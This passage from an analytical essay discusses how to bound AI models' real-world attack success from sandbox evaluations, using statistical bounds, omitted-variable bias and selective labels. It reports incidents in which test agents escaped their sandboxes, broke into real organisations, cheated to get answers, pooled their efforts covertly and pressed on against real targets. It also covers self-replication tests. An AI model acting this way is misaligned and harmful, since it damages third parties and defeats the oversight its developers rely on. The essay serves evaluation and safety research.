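This is better evidence about real networks than another success on a range would be, because AISI's engineers had left the flaws by accident. But it does not provide a success rate to compare with 3 in 10, because AISI does not report how many attempts failed and, in one of its three approaches, a security researcher directed the model and approved each action. A model's own reports can also mislead. When models only read the source code, they produced the most "high" and "critical" findings, but an experienced engineer judged many of these to be less serious than claimed or impossible to exploit.

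A larger pilot had similar trouble separating real weaknesses from false alarms. In the UK Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, teams from nine government organisations used models to scan published code for a month. They reported 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. Some were critical weaknesses, and some were already covered by other protections. Finding a weakness is an early stage of an attack, so the pilot can't show how often a model would complete the whole attack.

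At least one test has included a defended network. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, the contractor Booz Allen tested whether models could carry out an intrusion from first access to full control, and only Claude Mythos succeeded. Booz Allen scored the models from traffic records and security logs, not the models' own claims. It gave them no supporting software, so a better-equipped attacker might get further. This is a trade-press account of a company's own test, so it deserves less weight than AISI's reports, but it makes it harder to argue that models succeeded on AISI's ranges only because those ranges lacked defences.

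### Time horizons and real research work

Evaluators often summarise a model's ability to do software and research work as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that the model completes with a given probability. AISI used figures from METR, a research non-profit, to calculate that the 80% horizon for software tasks has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. One might infer that models can now take over much longer pieces of AI research.

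That inference assumes that real tasks resemble the test tasks, a condition AISI includes in its own example of a horizon. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, so long as those tasks resemble the ones in its suite. Test tasks come with a clear goal and a way to check the answer, but in a research project somebody often has to decide what is worth trying and whether a surprising result is real.

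Projects also consist of many tasks in a row. If a project needs ten tasks, the model succeeds at each 80% of the time, and one failure ruins the whole project, then the model completes the project 11% of the time. If a researcher catches and repairs half of the failures, the success rate rises to 90% for each task and 35% for the project. Horizons could therefore rise for a while with little visible change in how many real projects a model finishes alone.

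METR's time horizons are hard to compare with a developer's results on its own research tasks, such as OpenAI's, because the models, the tasks and the amount of help from staff may all differ. Readers may also disagree about whether a project succeeds when the model produces a result or only when researchers decide to use it. If one series rises and the other stays flat, any of these differences could be the cause, as could a real transfer gap.

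The longest tests may also be too easy to show where a model begins to fail. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's cyber tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. In such cases, the suite sets a lower bound on the model's time horizon but provides hardly any information about how it would do on longer tasks.

AISI makes a similar distinction in its tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to obtain computing power and copy itself onto it. Between early 2023 and summer 2025, the best success rate on 11 of these tasks rose from under 5% to over 60%. AISI still thought the models of the time were unlikely to replicate in real conditions, because the tasks were simplified and a model would have to complete several such actions in sequence without anyone noticing.

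### Tests that reached real organisations

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each reported that models under test had acted against real people or companies. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that left their isolated test environments and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review found six runs in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations in all. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

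Each body had made an assumption about the test environment that proved false.

| Tests | What the evaluators assumed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents could not reach the open internet or, in most tests, one another | They did both |
| Anthropic | The test machines were offline, as the prompt told the model | Internet access was open, because of a misunderstanding with the company's evaluation partner |
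| AISI | Agents would use the internet only to download tools for the task | Some agents used it to target real people and organisations |

The formulas in the earlier sections assume that the evaluator knows the test distribution P because she built the tests. In these cases she would have been wrong about P, because the models met environments that were not in the design. A success rate from those runs would not have estimated s(P), let alone s(Q).

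All the confidence limits for clean runs assume independent trials, and OpenAI's case undermines that assumption too. Agents working on separate tasks shared discoveries through an improvised message board and pooled their computing power, which OpenAI says took them well beyond what any individual agent might have achieved. When agents share what one of them has learned, their results can't each be counted as independent evidence. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group. Most agents had also obtained the expected answer by cheating, so their scores could have overstated the skill being tested, while the break-in revealed a different skill.

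OpenAI (2026) concluded in its first account, on 21 July, that the abilities AISI had measured in simulations "do apply in real-world settings". That is fair for at least one company's production systems. But the main model was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and it ran with reduced safeguards and a very large amount of compute. Hugging Face's staff and their own AI agents detected the activity and stopped it.

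Outside confirmation covers only part of the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research examined the period from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI traces the first message between agents to May.

In the Anthropic incidents, the models mistook real systems for part of a test, whereas writers on evaluation awareness usually worry about models that recognise a test. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, where its action would be wrong, but then decided it was still in a simulation. A newer internal model stopped once it worked out that the target was real. Anthropic cautions that three uncontrolled cases can't establish that newer models behave better. It also says that the safeguards on its released models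 would have blocked all of this behaviour.

AISI's figures come closest to a rate, but they count unsanctioned actions, not successful attacks. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. These runs were not independent either, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Errors in some prompts also led agents to believe they could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. OpenAI adds that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet. The rate might have been much lower with clearer instructions, but AISI notes that agents sometimes acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

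### What an incident can bound

A break-in at a real company proves that the model can breach at least one real environment, given the same access, compute and lack of safeguards. Like a success in a sandbox or a live trial, it sets a lower bound on what the model can do but not on s(Q), because the released version may have safeguards that stop the attack and most targets may be harder.

The victims were not a random sample of companies. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one of them with basic techniques. If only one target in 3,000 were that weak, a search of 9,000 would still include at least one about 95% of the time. The incident is therefore good evidence that such a model can find a badly defended company somewhere, but poor evidence about its chances against any particular one. Anthropic's figure of 6 runs in 141,006 is also not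 a success rate, because the larger number counts runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, not attempts to break into a company.

This evidence does not set an upper limit either. The models were looking for answers to test problems, and nobody was directing them to do as much damage as they could. A criminal with the same model could pick better targets and add human help. Some incidents may also have gone unnoticed. When Anthropic published, it had reached two organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

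The failed attempts are only weak evidence that later ones would fail. In AISI's most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant. A single failed attempt also doesn't rule out a high success rate, since the 95% upper confidence limit on the model's success rate is then 95%.

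An evaluator can still use these incidents to correct her set of environments by adding agents that share their work, test infrastructure that is open to attack, and bystanders outside the simulated network. She would need evidence about how people use the model to judge how common each of these could be in deployment.

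## When deployment data can narrow the set

Once people are using a model, the developer has logs of what they asked for and which tools they connected, so an evaluator no longer has to rely entirely on experts to judge how common human operators or large token budgets are. People who forecast from deployment records use them instead of an environment set, while someone who declares a set may accept them only as evidence about parts of it.

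Deployment records of environments show which tools, budgets and requests occur, and how often, so they help determine the deployment distribution Q. Testing the success rate s(e) requires records of outcomes, meaning whether the model succeeded.

In the worked example of an attack on a small company's network, the worst-case rate was 9% if attackers had both an employee's login and a human operator in at most a quarter of attempts. Suppose the developer's monitoring team has caught 200 attempted network attacks by users of an earlier model, and 30 of them combined a login with an operator. If these 200 are a random sample of all attempts, the share of such attempts is at most about 20% with 95% confidence. The worst-case rate falls to

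0.20 × 12% + 0.80 × 8% = 8.8%

With the logs, the developer can use a measured limit instead of an assumed one. But the 12% and the 8% still come from the sandbox, and the developer usually can't see inside the target's network to check them. If the model actually succeeded in 30% of attempts with a login and an operator, the overall rate could be as high as 12.4%, and the developer couldn't detect this from 2,000 more records of the same kind.

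*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, distinguishes covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its outcome does not, from concept shift, in which that relation changes too. An evaluator who combines sandbox success rates with the mix of inputs seen in deployment assumes covariate shift, and needs deployment outcomes to check that assumption.

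### When the logs leave something out

The assumption is more plausible if the logs record everything that affects success, but they rarely do. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, work out how much the omissions can matter. They start with labelled examples from one distribution and unlabelled texts from another, which here correspond to sandbox runs with known outcomes and deployment logs with unknown outcomes.

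They divide the shift between the two distributions into an observed part, which a model's numerical representation of the text captures, and an unobserved part. A variable can be unobserved because it isn't in the text, as is often the case with facts about the writer, or because the representation loses something a human reader would notice. For example, the logs of a network attack might show the token budget but not that the attacker has a friend at the company who reads out login codes.

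The evaluator can correct for the observed part. Let h stand for the recorded features of an attempt, g(h) for the success rate that a statistical model predicts from them, and w(h) for how many times more common those features are in deployment than in the tests. Her adjusted estimate is

average of g(h) over the deployment logs + average of w(h) × [outcome − g(h)] over the tests

The left-hand average applies the predictions to the deployment mix. The right-hand average corrects for prediction errors, which she can see only in the tests. If the recorded features include everything that matters and either the predictions or the weights are right, the estimate is accurate in large samples.

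This is the "short" estimate, because it uses a short list of variables. A "long" estimate would also use the variables nobody recorded, and it would equal the true deployment rate. The difference between them is the omitted variable bias, and its size is at most

ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

The evaluator can calculate σ and ν from her data. σ is the typical (root-mean-square) error of the predictions in the tests. ν² is the average squared weight, which is 1 when the recorded features are equally common in tests and deployment and rises as the two diverge. She has to make assumptions about the other three terms, the sensitivity parameters:

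- C_Y² is the share of the remaining variation in outcomes that the omitted variables would explain.
- C_D² is the proportion by which the average squared weight would rise if the weights took the omitted variables into account.
- ρ is the correlation between the errors that the omission causes in the predictions and in the weights.

An omitted variable therefore biases the estimate only if it affects success, it is more or less common in deployment than in testing, and those two relationships are correlated. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (Bach, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial built around a simulated example from Booking.com, explains that analysts typically set ρ to 1, its maximum. They can also set C_Y to 1 and still get a finite bound. C_D has no maximum, so the evaluator has to judge how much deployment could differ in ways nobody recorded.

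Suppose that the short estimate is 2% and σ is 0.14, about what she would get if the recorded features were useless for predicting success. With ν² = 1.5, ρ = 1, C_Y = 0.3 and C_D = 0.5, the bias is at most

1 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.14 × 1.22 ≈ 0.026

The omitted variables could add about 2.6 percentage points, so the deployment rate could be as high as 4.6%. If she set C_Y to 1, they could add 8.6 points, which would raise the limit to 10.6%.

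These limits start from the short estimate, but Lin and colleagues' worst-case formula mistakenly starts from the long one. Nobody can compute the long estimate without the missing variables, and anyone who could would already have the deployment rate and need no allowance for bias. Their own inequality limits how far the long estimate can be from the short one, as does the theorem they extend, which Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021) proved for treatment and policy effects in *Long Story Short*. The experiments probably also start from the short estimate, because the method reduces to the ordinary adjusted one when the sensitivity parameters are zero. The mistake therefore matters mainly to anyone who copies the formula.

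### Choosing the sensitivity parameters

The evaluator may find it easier to judge how much more common an unrecorded circumstance could be in deployment than to judge C_D directly. Suppose that, among attempts with the same recorded features, no omitted circumstance is more than Λ times as common in deployment as in the tests, or less than 1/Λ times as common. Then

C_D² ≤ (Λ − 1)²/Λ

Chernozhukov and colleagues prove this for treatment effects, and the same algebra works here. A C_D of 0.5 corresponds to a Λ of about 1.64. If insiders could be five times as common in deployment as in the tests, C_D could reach 1.79, and the omitted variables could add 9.2 points in the example instead of 2.6. Limiting Λ is stricter than necessary, because C_D depends on an average, so a very rare circumstance can have a large ratio without changing C_D much.

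She can also benchmark the parameters by treating a recorded variable as if it were missing. Suppose that, for an earlier model, 20% of test attempts and 40% of deployment attempts began with a stolen login. In the tests, that model succeeded in 10% of attempts with a login and in none without one. Leaving the login out of the records would have lowered the estimated deployment rate from 4% to 2%. This omission corresponds to C_D = 0.5 and C_Y ≈ 0.29, close to the values in the example. She can reuse these values if she thinks that nothing missing from the current logs matters more than the login did. Developers tend to record what they know is important, but attackers have good reason to hide an insider's help, so the logs may not show it.

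If she later learns some deployment outcomes, she can work backwards to the product of the three parameters. For example, if the true rate was 5% and the short estimate was 2%, the product was 0.03/(0.14 × 1.22), or about 0.175. She can't tell how much each parameter contributed. Since she now knows the rate for that deployment, the product is mainly useful for choosing the parameters for another one.

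Lin and colleagues tried this on competition mathematics. They tested GPT-4.1 on problems from a public collection that it had probably seen in training, and then on altered versions of those problems. The adjusted estimate was too optimistic for both superficial alterations and ones that changed a problem's logic, but the omitted variables were much stronger when the logic had changed. Most of the simpler language models used to represent the problems produced nearly the same representations for the originals and the harder versions, and gave a ν² close to 1. A value near 1 can therefore mean either that deployment resembles the tests or that the recorded features miss the difference.

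They also trained models to do well in the worst case. In a test on product reviews, they hid some of the features that determined the answer, and the advantage of these models over ordinary adjustment grew with the strength of the hidden features. On real data, the best value of ρ × C_Y × C_D was about 0.8 for rating how positive a sentence is, but about 0.06 for detecting hate speech on a different social media site, and larger values made the results worse. With σ and ν from the network example, 0.8 would add 14 percentage points to the limit and 0.06 would add 1, so a value from one task is a poor guide to another. These were all ordinary language tasks, with no attacker looking for whatever the records omit.

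The bound also has the same limitation as the chi-squared set under the first position. With no useful recorded features and with ρ and C_Y set to 1, it reduces to the formula for that set, with C_D² as the radius. It therefore assumes overlap on the omitted variables too. If the model never succeeded in the tests, σ is zero, so the estimated bias is zero however large the evaluator makes C_D.

### New directions of change

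The evaluator could learn more from the outcomes of several different deployments. If token budgets varied between them, she could learn how success depends on the budget and extrapolate to larger ones. She would learn nothing about the effect of a human operator unless at least one deployment involved one.

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang analyse this problem for a linear model in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (NeurIPS 2024; a 2025 revision keeps the same main theorem). They assume that the inputs shift between environments but the outcome depends on them in the same way everywhere. The data then determine the relation between inputs and outcome only along the directions in which the observed environments differed.

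If future shifts stay within the directions already seen in the data, the data determine a predictor's worst-case error, which Kostin and colleagues call its robust risk. If a shift goes in a new direction, the robust risk is only partially identified, meaning the data confine it to a range that more data from the same environments can't reduce to a single value.

The two kinds of direction also differ in how fast the error can grow. As shifts in familiar directions get larger, the worst-case squared error of the best predictor levels off. In new directions it keeps growing in proportion to γ′, a limit on the squared size of the shift. Once γ′ is large enough, the best achievable error is

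γ′ × C_ker² + the lowest worst-case error on familiar shifts for a predictor that ignores the new directions

C_ker limits how strongly the outcome could depend on the inputs in directions the data did not cover. This limit is an assumption, and Kostin and colleagues point out that without such a limit the worst case can be infinite.

As a simplified example, suppose we know from past deployments that each tenfold increase in the token budget adds 3 percentage points to the success rate, but none of those deployments used an operator. Experts think an operator adds between 0 and 2 points for each year of experience, so one with five years' experience could add anything from 0 to 10 points. A million more sessions without operators would make the 3-point figure more precise but would not narrow the range of 0 to 10.

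An evaluator can use past variation to shape her environment set. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) builds a set from the differences between two observed environments and allows stronger shifts in the same directions as a parameter γ increases. She could do the same with data from two periods of deployment. But *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) notes that similar linear methods protect only against shifts along the learned directions, so she would need a separate allowance, such as a contamination share, for other shifts.

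Relying too heavily on familiar directions can make predictions worse. Kostin and colleagues trained predictors of gene activity on normal cells and on cells in which researchers had switched off one gene. They tested the predictors on mixtures that included cells with a different gene switched off. Methods that exploit differences between environments did best when the test data contained only familiar shifts, but they did worse than ordinary least squares, which ignores the environments, when a third of the data came from unfamiliar shifts.

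The exact formulas hold only for linear models with squared error, so they can't give a figure for a network attack in which an operator helps only if the attacker also has a login. But with any model, estimating an operator's effect requires either data that include operators or an assumption about them.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose a developer knows the outcomes of 99% of 10 million sessions, and none of those sessions was harmful. The other 100,000 could all have been harmless or all harmful, so the overall rate of harm is between 0 and 1%. Collecting 100 million sessions would not narrow this range if the developer still knew only 99% of the outcomes and none of those was harmful, and up to a million sessions could then have been harmful.

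She could narrow the range by assuming that the unseen sessions resemble the others. The other 9.9 million sessions were all harmless, so the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm is about 0.3 per million. She would then expect at most 0.03 harmful sessions among the 100,000 unseen ones, whereas without the assumption the limit is all 100,000. She cannot test the assumption with the 9.9 million sessions.

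Statisticians call this a problem of selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart disease, defines it as a case in which an earlier decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. Courts face the same problem when they learn from past bail decisions, because they can't see how detained defendants would have behaved if released. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a range of possible answers for such situations. To get a single answer, it must assume that outcomes are missing at random given the recorded features, and that every kind of case has some chance of being observed.

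Safeguards can violate both assumptions, because they stop attempts that look dangerous and may stop every attempt of a certain kind. Suppose they stop 950 of 1,000 attempted attacks, and the other 50 get through but fail. While those safeguards are in place, the blocked attempts also count as failures, so the success rate is zero. But if attackers bypassed the safeguards or the developer removed them, up to 950 of the same attempts might succeed. The 50 failed attacks are weak evidence about the 950 blocked ones, because the safeguards may have let those 50 through for looking less dangerous.

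De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for biased samples often can't solve this problem, even if the records contain every relevant variable. For example, reweighting can't recover a kind of attempt that never appears among the observed outcomes.

Undetected misuse can distort the data on the mix of environments as well as on outcomes. The 200 attempted attacks in the first example were those the monitoring team caught. An attacker with a real employee's login and a human operator may look much like a legitimate user. If the team catches such attackers only a quarter as often as others, and they account for 20% of detected attempts, they account for 50% of all attempts. The worst-case rate then rises from 8.8% to the 10% threshold.

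Medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias, which arises when only selected patients receive the definitive test for a disease. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) tests a detector of signs of psychological risk in AI conversations. It warns that checks on unfamiliar data can sometimes show how many of a detector's warnings are correct, but generally can't show how many cases it misses or how common such cases are.

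The developer has no records from some environments. People can run an open-weight model on their own machines, and an unlaunched tool has no usage history.

Users also change their behavior in response to the model. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies decision-makers who see outcomes only for the people they accept, while the population reacts to the model in use. In one of its examples, a range of possible models accept only one kind of case, and every accepted case has the same outcome. The decision-maker never learns the outcomes of other kinds of cases, however many she accepts. If a filter blocks an attacker's requests, the attacker may reword them or split them between accounts, so a successful filter can make last month's mix of requests out of date.

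### Ways to observe more

Random audits deal with missing outcomes most directly, because the auditors choose cases without regard to what happened in them. Suppose they establish what happened in 3,000 sessions chosen at random from the 100,000 unseen ones and find no harm. The 95% upper limit on the number of harmful sessions then falls from 100,000 to about 100. But the auditors may need help from companies outside the developer's control to find out what happened, and they would need a much larger sample to rule out a handful of severe cases.

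Varying who decides whether to investigate a session can also narrow the set. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that one decision-maker might have observed an outcome that another did not. A developer could randomly assign suspicious sessions to reviewers who differ in how readily they investigate. The paper calls the assumptions needed for an exact answer overly strong and derives tight bounds for when they fail.

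It is harder to learn whether blocked attacks would have worked. A bank can learn about the applicants it rejects by lending to a few of them at random, but a developer can't responsibly let attacks through to see whether they work. The developer could rerun the blocked requests in a sandbox with the safeguards switched off. This would show what attackers ask for and how the model responds, but not whether the attacks would succeed against real targets, which still depends on the transfer gap.

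In a staged release, the developer gives access to a small group, observes the results and then admits more people. This limits the harm while the developer collects data. But if the early users are vetted security firms, a clean record among them does not bound what anonymous criminals would do. If the developer instead chose a tenth of all applicants at random, the results would apply to the rest, at least until people discovered and shared new techniques. However, random selection would admit some of the people whom vetting is meant to keep out.

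Incident reports are more useful for adding environments to the set than for removing them, because a lack of reports may only mean that nobody noticed the attacks. Two separate sources of reports can be used to roughly estimate the total number of attacks. Suppose the developer identifies 40 attacks, victims report 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The developer found 12 of the victims' 30, or 40%, so if the lists are independent, there were about 40/0.4 = 100 attacks. If the same easy-to-notice attacks tend to appear on both lists, the true number is higher.

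### When a gap carries over to the next model

Even with complete records of an old model, the evaluator has to decide what they mean for a new one. Suppose the old model succeeded in 2% of test attempts and 4% of deployment attempts, and the new one succeeds in 20% of test attempts. Her forecast of the new model's success rate in deployment depends on what she assumes will stay the same.

| What stays the same | Forecast for deployment |
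|---|---|
| The difference, 2 percentage points | 22% |
| The ratio of the odds, about 2.04 | 34% |
| The ratio of the rates, 2 | 40% |

The old model's results fit all three assumptions equally well. Carrying over the ratio of rates also stops making sense at high success rates, since a new model that succeeded in 60% of tests would be forecast to succeed 120% of the time.

For the difference, she can state the exact condition. Let A be the old model and B the new one, with the same tests and the same deployment distribution for both. Then

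gap of B − gap of A = [s_B(Q) − s_A(Q)] − [s_B(P) − s_A(P)]

The gap carries over if the new model has improved by the same number of percentage points in deployment as in the tests. This assumption is most plausible for a small update to the same model, when the tests cover the features that matter in deployment. It fails if the new model has become better at working with a human operator and the tests have no operators, because the gap then grows without any sign in the test results. It also fails if the developer trained the new model on tasks like the tests, which raises the test rate more than the deployment rate.

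Changes in evaluation awareness could also alter the gap. By one of Anthropic's measures, awareness rose even between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. The deployment distribution may change too, because a more capable model can attract attackers who had no use for the old one.

A statistical guarantee can fail when the same trained model is run with different settings. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested a method that is calibrated on questions with known answers, then gives a set of possible answers for each new question. The method is meant to guarantee that the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. The study varied only the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, and the numerical precision of the model's weights. On one benchmark, the sets contained the right answer 90.2%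 of the time, averaged across eight small models, when calibration and use had the same settings. When the settings differed, the average fell to 63.9%, and to 50.8% in the worst case.

On other models and datasets, the same kind of mismatch did little damage or even made the sets contain the right answer more often than guaranteed, so an evaluator can't apply a standard correction. Multiple-choice coverage is very different from dangerous capabilities, but a new model differs from its predecessor in far more than two settings.

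Doula and Mühlhäuser also test a cautious remedy, calibrating separately under every listed setting and using the most demanding threshold. The guarantee then holds for each setting on the list. By analogy, an evaluator could use the largest gap she has measured on any earlier model as the bound for the next one. If the order in which models appeared made no difference to their gaps, the chance that the next gap would exceed the largest of k earlier ones would be at most 1/(k + 1). That limit is 25% with three earlier models, and she would need 19 for 5%. No developer is likely to have comparable measurements on 19 models, and the order probably does matter, because later models are more capable.

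It is safer to treat an old gap as provisional and measure it again for each model. If auditors established the outcomes of 1,000 randomly chosen deployment attempts and found a 4% success rate, the 95% margin of error would be about 1.2 percentage points. Those outcomes exist only after release, so they come too late to inform the decision to release the model, but in a staged release they could still inform the decision to admit more users.
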